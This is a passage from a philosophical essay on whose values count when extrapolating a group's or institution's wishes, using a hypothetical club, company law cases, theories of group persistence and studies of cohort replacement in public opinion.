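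Better information would not always remove the dilemma. With enough facts about the quarry, the three would presumably agree on whether it is dangerous, but they might still disagree about whether a club is responsible for a hole somebody else dug. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) point out that an idealised individual could make her reasons and conclusions consistent. A group with this pattern of views can vote on its reasons or on its conclusions, but if it votes on both, the results may be inconsistent.

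Anyone who extrapolates the values of many people needs a rule for combining them, even if each of them has reflected perfectly. The group's own rule has a better claim than one an outsider invents, because its members have at least gone along with it. This is a good argument for consulting a group's procedures, but it isn't yet a reason to give weight to what earlier members decided.

### Decisions that nobody now in the group made

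Now spread the same questions over sixteen years, with a new committee each time.

| Year | Committee | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Ana, Ben, Chloe | Is the quarry dangerous? | Yes, by 2 to 1 |
| 2018 | Dev, Ella, Finn | Is the club responsible for it? | Yes, by 2 to 1 |
| 2026 | Gita, Hal, Iris | Must the club fence it? | Not yet decided |

Gita thinks the quarry is safe, Hal thinks it is not the club's responsibility, and Iris agrees with both. All three oppose the fence, and none of them took part in either earlier vote. Yet the two findings and the rule together require a fence. The committee can't vote against the fence and leave the record as it is, but it could withdraw the finding of danger with the votes of Gita and Iris, or the finding of responsibility with those of Hal and Iris.

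Pettit argues that a group cannot always withdraw an earlier judgment that conflicts with a new one. He imagines a political party that votes in March against raising taxes, in June for more defence spending and in September for more spending on everything else. Each vote could pass by two to one even if every member had a consistent budget. A third of the members would cut other programmes to pay for defence, a third would cut defence to pay for other programmes, and a third would raise taxes to pay for both. If the party adopted all three results, voters would laugh at it. If it always dropped an earlier promise to make room for a new one, it would lose their trust. Pettit allows a group to change its mind sometimes, but thinks its past judgments must often decide its later ones.

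Pettit adds that an opinion poll could find the same three majorities among the public. Nobody could fairly accuse the public of breaking its word, because it has no procedure for keeping its opinions consistent. The institution view therefore applies to a state, a party or a firm, but not to a loose collection of people such as everyone with the same surname, and perhaps not to humanity.

On the present-member view, the committee's unanimous opposition to the fence would settle the matter if it survived reflection. On the institution view, the earlier findings count until the club has a reason to withdraw them, and disliking their consequence is not enough. The institution view is easiest to defend when other people have relied on the record. If a neighbour took down her own fence because the club accepted responsibility in 2018, the club owes her more than an explanation that its committee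 has changed. If nobody has relied on a finding and everyone now thinks it false, there seems to be little reason for the club to keep it.

### Burke's partnership and Rubenfeld's commitments

The Irish-born politician Edmund Burke gave the best-known older argument for respecting what earlier people built. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), he described society as a partnership in science, art and virtue. Because such a partnership needs many generations to achieve its aims, he thought it included the dead and the unborn as well as the living. He saw the living as temporary holders of an estate, who shouldn't lay waste to it as if they owned it outright. He also thought each person's own stock of reason was small, so people would do better to draw on the accumulated experience of nations and ages.

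Not all of Burke's partners have a say. Jed Rubenfeld, an American constitutional lawyer, quotes a 1791 passage in which Burke wrote of the future that "we are to treat it like a ward". A guardian looks after a ward's property without asking for her opinion, so future citizens are beneficiaries in this picture. The dead can speak only through the laws and customs they left. Burke's point about experience is a good reason to be careful with arrangements that have worked for a long time, but not a reason to keep one that people know from experience to be harmful.

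Rubenfeld offers a democratic version of the idea. Rubenfeld (1998), in *The Moment and the Millennium*, rejects the assumption that a people governs itself only when its present will prevails. On this account, self-government means making lasting commitments and then living up to them, sometimes against the wishes of the current majority. Rubenfeld developed the theory in the book *Freedom and Time* (2001). The article gives three reasons for it:

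- People can't govern by their present will without earlier rules that determine who they are and what makes them equal.
- A law always reaches beyond the moment of its making. Thomas Jefferson thought that laws should lapse after about nineteen years, but if a nation can't bind itself for longer than that, it is unclear why a generation can bind itself until next week.
- Human freedom depends on projects that take time. A parent or a scholar who acted only on the wishes of the moment would be less free, because they could never carry out a plan of their own.

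The first reason, which restates the boundary problem, is sound. The second works against Jefferson's dividing line, but it shows only that some laws must last for some time. The third is the most attractive but the least well supported. A scholar who finishes a book keeps a commitment she made herself, while an American who obeys the Constitution of 1787 keeps one that other people made. The comparison works only if the nation is the same agent throughout, which Jefferson denied.

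Rubenfeld also explains why consulting an institution differs from consulting its founders. Some American judges look for what the public understood the Constitution to mean when it became law. In Rubenfeld's view, they treat it as the voice of the people alive at that time, which amounts to applying the present-member view to the members of that period. Rubenfeld would have judges ask what the nation committed itself to, which may go well beyond what anyone in the eighteenth century expected.

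### Three ways to extrapolate an institution

Suppose somebody accepts all this and asks what an institution would value with more knowledge and more time to think. The question could mean at least three things.

One way to consult the institution is to keep its existing rules for votes, quorums and vetoes but give it better information and no deadline. A court would hear every relevant argument, and a committee would read every report before it voted.

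Another approach is to interpret the institution's charter and record in their best light. In *Law's Empire* (1986), the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared judges to novelists who write a book together, one chapter each. Each new chapter has to fit what came before, and where several continuations fit, the writer chooses the one that makes the whole novel best. Dworkin imagined a writer who joins late in *A Christmas Carol*. Given the earlier chapters, she might be able to make Scrooge wicked by nature or a good man corrupted by business, but she couldn't ignore his miserliness.

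Legislators sometimes argue this way. Ferejohn's *Legislation, Planning and Deliberation* treats a legislature as a single planner that continues as its members come and go. The United States Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935 and returned to it in 1939, 1950, 1972 and 1983, usually to expand it. In Ferejohn's account, Congress acted each time as though the country had made a long-term promise of income in old age and had to keep it. When Republicans later proposed private accounts, they could present these as a better way to keep the promise under modern conditions, and their opponents could reply that the accounts guaranteed too little to keep it. Both sides would then be arguing about what the same commitment required.

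Ferejohn thinks later legislators are often better placed than the original ones to say what a law is for, because they have seen how it works. This is a modest, real-life example of extrapolation, and it leaves room for serious disagreement because the record alone doesn't determine how much security the promise included.

The remaining possibility is to let the institution revise its own rules repeatedly. *R*₀ denotes its present rules, and *F*(*R*) denotes the rules it would adopt if it applied rules *R*, with full information, to the question of what its rules should be. The procedure calculates *R*₁ = *F*(*R*₀), then *R*₂ = *F*(*R*₁), and so on. It stops if it reaches rules *R* that the institution would choose to keep, so that *F*(*R*) = *R*. It might instead cycle forever. Yudkowsky's plan for coherent extrapolated volition can rewrite itself in a similar way.

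### Where the readings diverge

The club's wood separates the three. Suppose that a disease has made the trees liable to fall and every path is now unsafe. Of the 100 members, 60 would still prefer on reflection to sell the wood, and 40 would keep it open. The charter contains four rules:

1. The club must keep the wood open to the public.
2. A majority of members may close a path for as long as it is unsafe.
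3. Removing the duty in rule 1 takes two thirds of the members.
4. Changing any other rule, including rule 3, takes a simple majority.

In the one relevant episode on record, the club spent most of its savings clearing fallen trees after a great storm and reopened the main path within a year.

| Reading | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Run the existing rules | The 60 fall short of the 67 votes they need to remove the duty, so they use rule 2 to close every path, which costs least | The wood is shut, perhaps for decades |
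| Interpret the charter and record | The power to close paths protects visitors while the club makes them safe, as it did after the storm | The club pays to make a route safe and reopens it |
| Revise the rules repeatedly | The 60 first use rule 4 to lower the threshold in rule 3 to a simple majority, then remove the duty | The club sells the wood |

The last result matches what the present-member view gave when the trees were healthy, because people still have to fill the seats and vote while the procedure runs. If the extrapolation keeps the present 100 members in their seats for ever, repeated revision gives them whatever the rules allow them to reach. If it lets members leave and join as they would in life, most of the seats will eventually go to people who prefer a lease. "Unlimited time" is therefore ambiguous for an institution in a way that it isn't for a person. Running the existing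 rules has the same problem, though the rules restrain the members more.

Small details of drafting can also change the outcome. If changing rule 3 had required two thirds, the 60 could not have lowered the threshold, and repeated revision would also have ended with closed paths. A sensible founder might write such a protection on purpose, but many real loopholes are accidental and therefore poor evidence of what an institution values.

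The interpretive reading depends least on who currently belongs to the club, so it differs most clearly from the present-member and future-member views. But it depends heavily on the interpreter. A different reader might say that the storm was a single emergency, that the club was richer then, and that the charter never required the club to ruin itself.

### Directors and the company itself

Company law already requires people to act for an organisation whose owners keep changing. In the United Kingdom, directors owe their general duties to the company. Section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to act in the way they consider, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success "for the benefit of its members as a whole" (the members are usually the shareholders). Directors must also have regard to the long-term consequences of a decision, employees' interests, relations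 with suppliers and customers, effects on the community and the environment, the company's reputation, and fairness between members.

The words "as a whole" stop a director from favouring one group of shareholders, but leave open whether the whole includes people who will buy shares later. An English case from before the Act suggests that it can. In 1969, Scientologists joined the National Association for Mental Health in large numbers, hoping to change its policies, and its council expelled about 300 of them. The judge, Robert Megarry, declined to order their reinstatement. He thought that the interests of present and future members, taken as a whole, were a helpful way to express the company's interests in human terms.

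Section 172 goes further for organisations like the club. If a company has purposes other than benefiting its members, its directors must promote those purposes instead. The directors of a company that exists to keep a wood open would have to pursue public access even if most members preferred the money, until the company's purpose was lawfully changed.

The Supreme Court of Canada distinguished the company from its shareholders more sharply in *BCE Inc. v. 1976 Debentureholders* (2008). Investors had agreed to buy BCE, the parent of the telephone company Bell Canada, for about 52 billion Canadian dollars. Bell Canada would guarantee about 30 billion dollars of the debt financing the purchase, and some of its existing bonds lost roughly a fifth of their value. Shareholders approved the deal with almost 98% of the votes cast, but bondholders challenged it in court.

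The bondholders lost. The court held that directors owe their duty to the corporation, not to shareholders, bondholders or anyone else with an interest in it. If those groups' interests conflict with the corporation's, directors must put the corporation first, which for a continuing business means its long-term interests. The court declined to hold that shareholders must always prevail, and it left directors to decide what served the company within the limits of reasonable business judgment. The purchase of BCE collapsed anyway in December 2008, after accountants doubted that the company would be solvent with so much debt.

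These rules are useful evidence that judges and directors can work with the idea of an organisation's own good, but weaker evidence about its values. Both laws treat the company mainly as a beneficiary, much as a trustee treats a child, and leave living directors to judge what would be good for it. BCE's directors approved a plan that might have ruined the company.

### Whether only minds can reflect

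Many people will object that this approach takes a figure of speech literally. The philosopher Anthony Quinton argued in the 1970s that groups have beliefs only metaphorically. On his account, saying that the working class is determined to resist a law means that all or most workers are. If he is right, extrapolating an institution's values can only mean extrapolating the values of some people and attributing the result to the institution.

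Pettit replies that institutions reason through their members, but that their conclusions are not the sum of their members' conclusions. In the clearest case, the three workers gave up their pay rise because their company had reached a judgment that none of them held. Pettit doesn't claim that the company has a separate consciousness. If we copied all the workers, with their opinions and their willingness to follow the procedure, we would also copy the company's judgment. But we couldn't find that judgment by counting how many workers agreed with it.

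Pettit concedes that group agents have no senses or feelings and think about only a narrow range of matters, and he calls them persons of a "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety". In *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, he also rejects the view that such agents are merely a useful way of talking. One can accept most of his reply without settling that dispute. An extrapolation requires some fact about what the group's procedures and commitments imply, and such facts can exist even if the group is not conscious.

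A more troubling objection is that members can vote strategically. Moen argues that List and Pettit overlook this, and that treating the group as an agent therefore doesn't help to explain what it does. If the quarry committee lets its findings decide about the fence, for example, Ana can stop the fence by voting that the quarry is safe, although she believes it is dangerous. The committee will then record by two votes to one that the quarry is safe, even though two of its three members think it is dangerous. Somebody who later interprets the record in its best light will be relying on a finding that Ana produced by voting insincerely.

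An extrapolation could estimate how living members would have voted if they had voted sincerely. For older decisions, it would need evidence of what people really thought, which minutes seldom contain. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* describes one way to study the problem in the United States Supreme Court. Some of the court's decisions rest on stated premises that only a minority of the judges accepted. If those premises guide later cases as strongly as reasoning that a majority accepted, the court seems to have views of its own. If they have less influence, the court's views look more like those of its members.

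### Institutions that began in injustice

An old institution's record may include conquest, slavery or the exclusion of women, and an extrapolation that is faithful to the record may preserve them. The eighteenth-century French economist Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot made a related complaint that charitable endowments tied later generations to the whims of ignorant founders. He remarked that if everyone who had ever lived had a tombstone, people would have to knock the tombstones down to find land to farm.

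Rubenfeld's theory contains a partial answer. A people often writes a constitutional guarantee to say "never again" to something it has done. The injustice then becomes a fixed example of what the guarantee forbids, and judges must, in Rubenfeld's words, "elaborate and extrapolate" from it. The Fourteenth Amendment to the United States Constitution, adopted in 1868, promises everyone the equal protection of the laws. The central examples of what it forbids are the Black Codes, which Southern states used to restrict the lives of freed slaves after the Civil War.

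In 1873, the Supreme Court let Illinois bar women from practising law. One justice explained that women's natural timidity made them unfit for many occupations and that their Creator had given them a different mission. Rubenfeld accepts that the ruling matched what people expected of the Fourteenth Amendment when it was new. But defenders of slavery and the Black Codes had made the same sort of argument about black people. A judge who accepts that argument about women therefore betrays the amendment's commitment, whatever its authors expected. The institution's record supports a better answer than most of its members would have given at the time.

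Consulting the institution works only after it has made a suitable commitment. The Constitution of 1787 protected the slave trade for twenty years and required free states to return people who had escaped. Abolitionists disagreed about whether interpretation could save it. William Lloyd Garrison burned a copy in public, while Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, came to argue that its text and stated aims were against slavery. Douglass's reading became law only after the Civil War and new amendments.

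Rubenfeld speaks of a nation living under commitments of its own making, but enslaved people had no part in making the original ones. The interpreter's duty to put the record in its best light can't change that, and it may lead her to describe the record as better than it was. When an institution has a history like this, the living people it wronged have a strong claim to be heard in their own right, which the record alone can't satisfy.

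### The power of those who interpret

The last objection is that someone has to interpret an institution's purposes. Whoever decides what the club is for can overrule its members in its name, and may honestly mistake personal convictions for the club's purposes.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron developed this objection against a familiar defence of constitutional courts. Some writers compare a people adopting a constitution to Ulysses, who orders his crew to tie him to the mast so that he can hear the sirens without swimming to his death. Waldron answers that the crew carry out a precise order, whereas judges apply abstract phrases about which reasonable people disagree. He adds that Ulysses is sane when he gives the order and enchanted later, but a constitution's authors and later legislators are just different people with different opinions, and neither group's opinion is more authentically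 the nation's.

Kis, in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009), accepts both differences but thinks that if they made courts incompatible with self-government, they would make legislatures incompatible with it too. Elected representatives are also a small part of the people, who may disagree with them, and representatives too use their own judgment instead of following orders. Kis also argues that people need a settled procedure before they can act as a group at all, even if none of them is ever irrational.

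Kis is right that every large group needs officials who use their judgment. But voters can remove a representative at the next election, and they usually can't remove a constitutional judge. Rubenfeld admits that judges may change a commitment until it is no longer the one the nation wrote down, and treats this as an unavoidable risk of governing over time. The risk would be greater if an AI or a panel of experts extrapolated an institution's purposes once and then acted on the result with nobody able to correct it.

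The club could reduce the danger by asking several people to interpret the charter separately and publish their reasons. Wide disagreement among them would show that the record settles little. The club could also let members reject an interpretation, though the 60 who want to sell might then reject any reading that kept the wood open. Requiring a two-thirds vote to reject would protect the charter from them but give the interpreters more power. Even careful interpreters would need to know which decisions belong in the record, which is hard to say when a club has merged with another or a state has gone through a revolution.

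## When a group with different members is still the same group

The institution view starts from what a group has already decided, so anyone applying it must identify which past decisions were that group's. Anyone applying the future-member view must likewise identify which body will be the club in thirty years before counting the people who will join it by then. The present-member view requires only a list of today's members, which would still be usable if they all resigned tomorrow. But it avoids the problem only if the procedure consults people once. If the procedure keeps adding newcomers, as Moret proposed, whoever runs it must identify the group they are joining.

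We can't explain how a group persists just by representing it as a function from times to sets of people, because one such function returns a club's members this year and a fishing boat's crew next year. We need a theory of persistence to distinguish the functions that track a single group from those that don't.

### Groups as nothing more than their members

The simplest theory is that a group is just the people in it. Lasagni (2022), in *Social Groups and the Problem of Persistence through Change*, tests this theory on the editorial board of a philosophy journal. When one editor retires and another takes her place, the theory implies that the old board has ended and a new one has started. The club with the wood would likewise end whenever one of its 100 members left. It would then have no future members for the future-member view to add, and its record would go back only to the last resignation.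 The present-member view would win, but only because no club could survive a change in membership.

Wilhelm defends a milder version in *Pluralities, Counterparts, and Groups*. On this view, a group is some people at a single moment, and "the Supreme Court had Scalia as a member" is true because a similar enough group at an earlier moment included him. How similar the groups must be depends on the context. This fits how people talk, but it means the question "which later body is the club?" may have different answers for different purposes.

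In 2004 the philosopher Gabriel Uzquiano raised an objection that doesn't depend on anybody leaving. Richardson sets it out in *Social Groups Are Concrete Material Particulars*. Suppose the justices of the United States Supreme Court also make up a Special Committee on Judicial Ethics, and the two bodies always have exactly the same members. While the justices hear an ordinary case, the court is in session but the committee is not. Only the court has the power to interpret the Constitution. If each body were simply those nine people, the court and the committee would be one thing, and one thing can't be both in session and not in session at the same time. So a group seems to be more than its members.

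Some philosophers resist the conclusion that there are two groups. *The Chief Supreme Court Justice* replies that the same reasoning would suggest that the chief justice was two people if he also chaired the committee. Nobody would conclude that, since one man can hold two posts. Richardson thinks people see two groups because they perceive two conflicting sets of norms.

Even if these replies succeed, an extrapolation still has to distinguish the court from the committee. The nine justices may want one thing for the court and another for the committee, so anyone who consults them has to tell them which body the question is about. A list of their names doesn't identify the body, even on the present-member view.

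### Groups as organisations

In *Politics*, Aristotle argued that a city becomes a different city when its form of government changes, because he thought of a city as a partnership of citizens in a constitution. He compared this to the way the same singers can make up a tragic chorus and then a comic one. He had in mind cities where a democracy had replaced a tyrant and people refused to honour old contracts because, they said, the tyrant had made them and the city had not. An alternative is to call a city the same while its citizens die and others are born, just as a river stays the same while its water flows away.

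The philosopher Katherine Ritchie argues that an organised group has a structure, meaning a set of positions and the relations between them, and that its members are the people who fill those positions. The Supreme Court can therefore remain the same group even after every justice has been replaced. Ritchie also allows a group to survive some changes of structure, but doesn't say how many.

Epstein (2017), in *What are social groups?*, objects that Ritchie's test of identity would allow a group to have a completely different structure at every moment. He adds that origins matter, because a particular act creates a senate or a company board. He also doubts that one rule fits every kind of group. If the same musicians play on a street corner on Monday and again on Tuesday, he counts two groups, because such a group ends when the music stops for more than a few minutes. A university committee,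 by contrast, can go for months without meeting and lasts until the faculty disbands it. A rule that fits a club may therefore not fit a nation.

Lasagni keeps the structural approach but argues that keeping the same structure is neither always necessary nor always sufficient for a group to remain the same group. The rock band Florence and the Machine has changed its musicians several times since 2007, and its fans still treat it as the same band. If the singer, Florence Welch, left and was replaced, it arguably would not be the same band even with the same positions, because only she can fill hers. Lasagni suggests that the Italian party Forza Italia may have needed Silvio Berlusconi in the same way. Berlusconi died in 2023, and the party carried on under Antonio Tajani, so people may be too quick to think a group can't outlive its leader.

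A group can also survive a change in its structure, as long as its foundations allow the change. Lasagni imagines a prize committee that switches from majority voting to unanimity. The committee survives the switch if its charter permits either method, but if the charter forbids unanimity, a different committee is now awarding the prize. The Italian parliament survived a cut from 945 elected members to 600 because the constitution allowed it.

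This test gives odd results in both directions. The club's rules let its members lower the threshold for changing the charter and then sell the wood. Every step is lawful, so the club counts as the same club even with money and no wood. But under the test, a committee that breaks one voting rule in its charter stops existing. Lasagni expects such a committee to face sanctions, but it is more natural to punish a committee that broke its rules than a new one that never had them. The test is better at showing whether a group had the authority to change than whether it survived the change.

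Kit Fine's *The Identity of Social Groups* (2020) offers a more general account. It uses two ideas, which *There Are no Empty Groups* (Strohmaier 2019) illustrates with a reading group. A rigid embodiment consists of particular people in a particular relation, written ⟨Rory, Paris, Doyle / *R*⟩. A variable embodiment has a principle, *F*, that picks out one such arrangement at each time. When Marty joins, *F* picks out ⟨Rory, Paris, Doyle, Marty / *R*⟩, and when Paris makes herself leader, the relation changes from *R* to *R*′. The reading group remains the same group because the same principle picks out all three arrangements. The account also explains Uzquiano's case, since the same nine people stand in different relations in the court and the committee.

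Fine doesn't supply the principle, however. For the reading group it might be "whoever meets at Rory's house" or "whoever carries on with the list of books", and these could pick out different people if the members quarrel. A country is harder still, because Fine treats it as a whole whose parts include both a territory and a political state, which give it different features. France has a temperate climate because of its territory and belongs to the United Nations because of its state. The theory leaves open whether France's values come from its people or from its state, which is the question the three views dispute.

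### A court with no members

In a 2015 book, Epstein suggested that the Supreme Court could exist without any members, as it perhaps did in 1789 before anyone had joined it. If so, it could still exist after all nine justices resigned at once. The court's power to overrule lower courts, for example, doesn't seem to come from the particular people who sit on it.

Strohmaier answers that this objection confuses a type with an instance of it. If a president dies before anyone else takes the oath, the presidency still exists and still carries the power to pardon, but there is no president. An empty court is likewise a role that no group currently fills. This reply works well for courts but is awkward for companies, because Strohmaier has to distinguish Microsoft the type from Microsoft the actual group. A company with no people or other physical parts can't strictly own patents, so saying that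 it does must mean that it would own them if somebody filled the role.

The three views differ sharply on how to work out what the court values on the afternoon of the resignations. On the present-member view, there is nobody to consult. On the future-member view, one can still consult later justices, and on the institution view, one can still interpret more than two centuries of decisions. If Strohmaier is right, though, the next nine justices may be a new group in an old role, as each new president is a new person in an old role. The precedents would then belong to the role, and the institution view would be about roles more than groups. That seems a small concession, since judges already follow precedents because of the office they hold.

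### Parfit's club

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes a club that meets for several years and then stops. Some years later, a few of its members form a club with the same name and the same rules. Have they revived the old club or started another one just like it?

If the old club had a rule about when a later club counts as the same one, that rule settles the matter. If it had no such rule, no law applies, and the people involved have no answer, Parfit thinks "this is the same club" is neither true nor false. Nothing remains to discover, because the existence of a club just involves people meeting and acting under its rules, and we already know who met and when. He calls such a question empty. People can still choose an answer, but they are choosing between two descriptions of the same events.

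This is convincing about what happened, but people may still need to know what to do. Suppose the wood's owners stop meeting in 2030 and thirty of them start again in 2036. The neighbour with the dangerous quarry beside her garden will want to know whether the new club accepts the old club's responsibility for it. If the question is empty, she has no reason to expect more research to settle it, but she still needs the fence built.

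### A split, a merger and two revolutions

On 1 January 1993, Czechoslovakia split into the Czech Republic, with about 10 million people, and Slovakia, with about 5 million. Suppose that a month earlier the trustees of a fund for "the people of Czechoslovakia" had tried to work out what that people would want on reflection. Under the present-member view, the base would have been the country's roughly 15 million citizens. Under the future-member view, the trustees would have had to decide whether the base included a child born in Brno or Bratislava in 1995. The two new states are distinct, so they can't both be the same state as Czechoslovakia, and their governments decided that neither was. Both joined the United Nations as new members, whereas Russia had taken over the Soviet Union's seat just over a year earlier. They divided most of the federation's movable property two to one, in line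 with population.

Firms reorganize often, and Diamantis (2022) notes in *Corporate Identity* that they can split, merge or replace any of their parts "with the stroke of a pen". For example, a manufacturer with 600 staff, known for repairing its products for life, might merge with a rival that has 200 staff and has always promised the lowest price. On a structural account, if the rival becomes a division of the manufacturer, the manufacturer survives and the rival does not. If managers completely redesign both, neither firm survives. Lawyers may choose which company survives on paper for tax reasons, which are a poor basis for preferring one firm's values.

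Diamantis's earlier article, *Successor Identity*, explains that under American law a merged firm answers for the crimes of every firm that went into it, regardless of which firm survived. Criminal law is supposed to punish only the one who committed the crime, yet a merged firm can't be identical to two firms that were separate. The article proposes basing the merged firm's liability on what it inherited from them. When a firm buys another's assets instead of merging with it, courts already consider more than what the deal is called. According to Financier Worldwide's *Inheriting the wind*, the buyer normally escapes the seller's liabilities, but it may not if ownership, management and operations carry on much as before.

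A revolution can replace the state while keeping nearly all the people. The revolutionary governments of Russia and Iran each treated the old state's dealings in the way that suited their own finances. In 1918 the Bolshevik government cancelled the tsars' debts, much as Aristotle's citizens had disowned their tyrant's contracts. After 1979 Iran's new government instead claimed money that the Shah had paid the United States for weapons, and in 2016 the Americans agreed to return 400 million dollars with 1.3 billion in interest.

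Aristotle wrote that whether a new state should keep the old one's agreements is "quite another question" from whether it is the same state. He also warned that people who disown a tyrant's acts because he ruled by force would have to disown the acts of some democracies too. His distinction helps the institution view, because a state could have some obligation to honor its predecessor's commitments without being the same state.

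The table gives the base that each account yields. Its last row uses degrees of continuity instead of identity.

| Account | Czechoslovakia splits | The two firms merge | A revolution replaces the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of members | Only the citizens on the list | Only the people in each firm on the chosen date | The same people as before, until one dies or leaves |
| Same structure | Nobody born after 1992, and a record that stops there | The manufacturer's later members and its record, if it absorbs the rival | Citizens of a new state, with a new record |
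| Changes the rules allow | The same, because parliament ended the federation by law | Whatever both firms' rules provide for | The same, because the revolution broke the old rules |
| Embodiment | Later citizens of both states if *F* follows the people, nobody if it follows the federation | Depends on whether *F* follows the products, the staff or the legal company | All later citizens if *F* follows the people |
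| Degree of continuity | Later citizens of both states, with partial weight | Both firms' people and records, with partial weight | Later citizens with high weight, the old constitution with little |

### Identity or degree of continuity

Parfit argued that identity is not what matters, even for people. If one person divided into two, each with his memories and plans, neither would be him, because they would be two different people. But each would preserve nearly everything that makes survival worth wanting. The Czech and Slovak case is similar. A Slovak born in 1995 may share a language, a history and many loyalties with the Slovaks of 1992, and it would be strange to ignore those ties because the federal parliament had dissolved itself.

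Parfit (1973) distinguishes two relations, connectedness and continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering a particular day. Continuity is a chain of such links, and Parfit defines it so that it has no degrees. *Sports Teams and Spacetime Worms*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes an English cricket team that was started by journalists at a magazine called *Now!* and outlived the magazine. By about 2004, every player from the magazine had left, and friends of friends had replaced them. An unbroken chain of players still connected the team to its founders, but there was no longer a direct link of membership.

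Older institutions can lose even more. The English Crown has lasted from Egbert in the ninth century to Elizabeth II and beyond, but Rust (2019) argues in *Institutional Identity* that no single set of rules or functions has lasted through all its stages. Gradual change can thus alter an institution as much as a revolution would, without any date on which the old one ended.

Connectedness could give later members partial weight. Suppose that every year ten of the club's 100 members, chosen at random, leave and ten people join. After *t* years the club can expect to have kept a share 0.9ᵗ of its original members, which is 48% after seven years and 12% after twenty. If each newcomer's weight equals that share in the year she joins, all future members together weigh

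10 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 90,

however far ahead the club looks. The 100 present members always have more than half the total. As before, eight newcomers in ten want to lease the wood. When everyone counted equally, the lease overtook the sale in the eighth year. It now does so in the eighteenth, and it never wins an outright majority.

Someone who joins in 2060 might object that she will be as full a member as anybody. A defender could reply that her weight falls because the club has changed, and would fall more slowly if the club changed less. But the calculation measures change only by which members remain. A monastery that replaces every monk in a century but keeps its rule word for word has lost all its connectedness if we count shared members, and none if we count shared rules. The first measure favours the people alive now, while the second favours the institution. Asking how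 connected the group is to its past, instead of whether it is the same group, therefore still requires a choice between the views, although it allows a compromise.

For values, it still seems better to treat being the same group as a matter of degree. An account of what a group cares about can draw on two predecessors, or pass to two successors, without contradiction. Debts and property often require a yes-or-no answer about whether the group is the same, because a neighbour sending a bill, for example, needs a single debtor.

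### What to do when there is no answer

A procedure should first look for a rule that the group made for itself, such as a club's clause on refounding or a treaty between two halves of a country. If it finds none, it can run the extrapolation on each plausible base and act where the results agree. Suppose that 20 of the 30 people who restarted the club would on reflection sell the wood, while the old charter requires the club to keep it open. Both the restarters and the charter might still support making the quarry safe, so the club could fence the quarry now, whether or not it is the same club as before, and leave the sale for later.

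Waiting for agreement favours whoever wants no change. The 20 would be right to complain if the delay never ended, and each additional candidate for "the same club" makes agreement less likely. When a decision can't wait, weighting the candidates by their continuity with the old club is fairer than choosing one and ignoring the rest, as long as someone explains the weights.

The thirty could also vote to call themselves the same club. For Parfit this would only be a choice of description, but here the description decides whose wishes count and who must pay for the fence. People will tend to choose the description that benefits them, as the Russian and Iranian governments did. It is safer to write the rule before anyone knows whom it will favour. The club might make a rule that if it fails to meet for two years, the wood and all its duties pass to a named charity. Such a rule cannot deal with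 slow change, in which the club meets every month while its members, and perhaps their opinions, change.

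## Whether groups change their values by reflection or by replacing people

Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most would recoil from marriages between black and white people, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to such marriages. Other people would be horrified that federal law had imposed the end of slavery on every state. Yudkowsky uses the comparison to ask whether the past should have a veto over the future. He thinks something about humanity's future is bound to horrify people alive now.

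Nobody lived through the whole of this change, and the population grew from about 5 million in 1800 to 281 million in 2000. The right to vote also expanded. Most voters in 1800 were white men, and many states also required them to own property or pay taxes. Constitutional amendments later barred states from denying people the vote because of their race (1870) or sex (1920), though Southern states kept most of their black citizens from voting until the 1960s.

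Part of the difference between the two Americas therefore didn't require anyone to reconsider their values. Almost 900,000 people were living in slavery in 1800, and they didn't need further reflection to oppose it. When their descendants gained the vote, the average opinion of the electorate would have moved even if no white voter's opinion had changed.

Extrapolating a group's values from its present members alone assumes that those members could reach the group's later values by thinking further. That assumption is in doubt if the group's values have mostly changed through replacement, where people leave and others with different values join, without anyone changing their mind. Slow replacement is hard to notice because nearly all the members stay the same from one day to the next.

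### Splitting a change in two

Suppose 40 of the club's 100 members want to let dogs into the wood. Ten years later, 50 members have left, 50 new people have joined, and 60 members want to let dogs in. Among the 50 who stayed, support has risen from 20 to 22, or from 40% to 44%. Among the newcomers, 38 are in favour, or 76%.

Let *s* be the share of members who stayed, *S*₀ and *S*₁ their support before and after, *L*₀ the earlier support among those who left, and *N*₁ the support among newcomers. If the group stays the same size, then

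change in support = *s*(*S*₁ − *S*₀) + (1 − *s*)(*N*₁ − *L*₀).

People who changed their minds contributed 0.5 × (44 − 40) = 2 points to the rise, and replacement contributed 0.5 × (76 − 40) = 18 points, or 90% of it.

This result depends on the leavers and stayers having started with similar views. If support for dogs had started at 30% among the leavers and 50% among the stayers, overall support would still have risen from 40% to 60%, but support among the stayers would have fallen to 44%. Changes of mind would then have lowered overall support by 3 points, and replacement would have raised it by 23. A club that recorded only its totals couldn't distinguish between these two cases.

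Most opinion surveys question different people each time, so nobody can sort the respondents into stayers and leavers. The sociologist Glen Firebaugh found a way to estimate how much of a change in opinion comes from people changing their minds and how much from replacement of the population. In *Where does social change come from?* (1992), he complained that discussions of public opinion usually assume the first and forget that opinion can also change "because publics change". He applied his method to American attitudes towards gender roles between 1972 and 1988 and found that both contributed substantially to the move away from traditional views. Replacement moved opinion steadily in one direction, while the effect of people changing their minds was erratic from one survey to the next.

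One version of the method groups people by year of birth. For example, people born in 1940 who answer this year's survey stand in for people born in 1940 who answered an earlier one. The researcher then estimates how much opinion shifts each year among people born in the same year, and how much it differs between people born a year apart. Multiplying the yearly shift by the number of years between the surveys gives the change within birth cohorts. Multiplying the difference in opinion between people born a year apart by the rise in the population's average birth year gives the change due to replacement.

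Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, did this with the General Social Survey, which has tracked Americans' opinions since 1972. The share who said sex between two adults of the same sex is "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. The table gives each part in percentage points. The parts don't add up exactly because the method fits straight lines to a trend that was not straight.

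| Period | Change within birth cohorts | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 | +8.2 |
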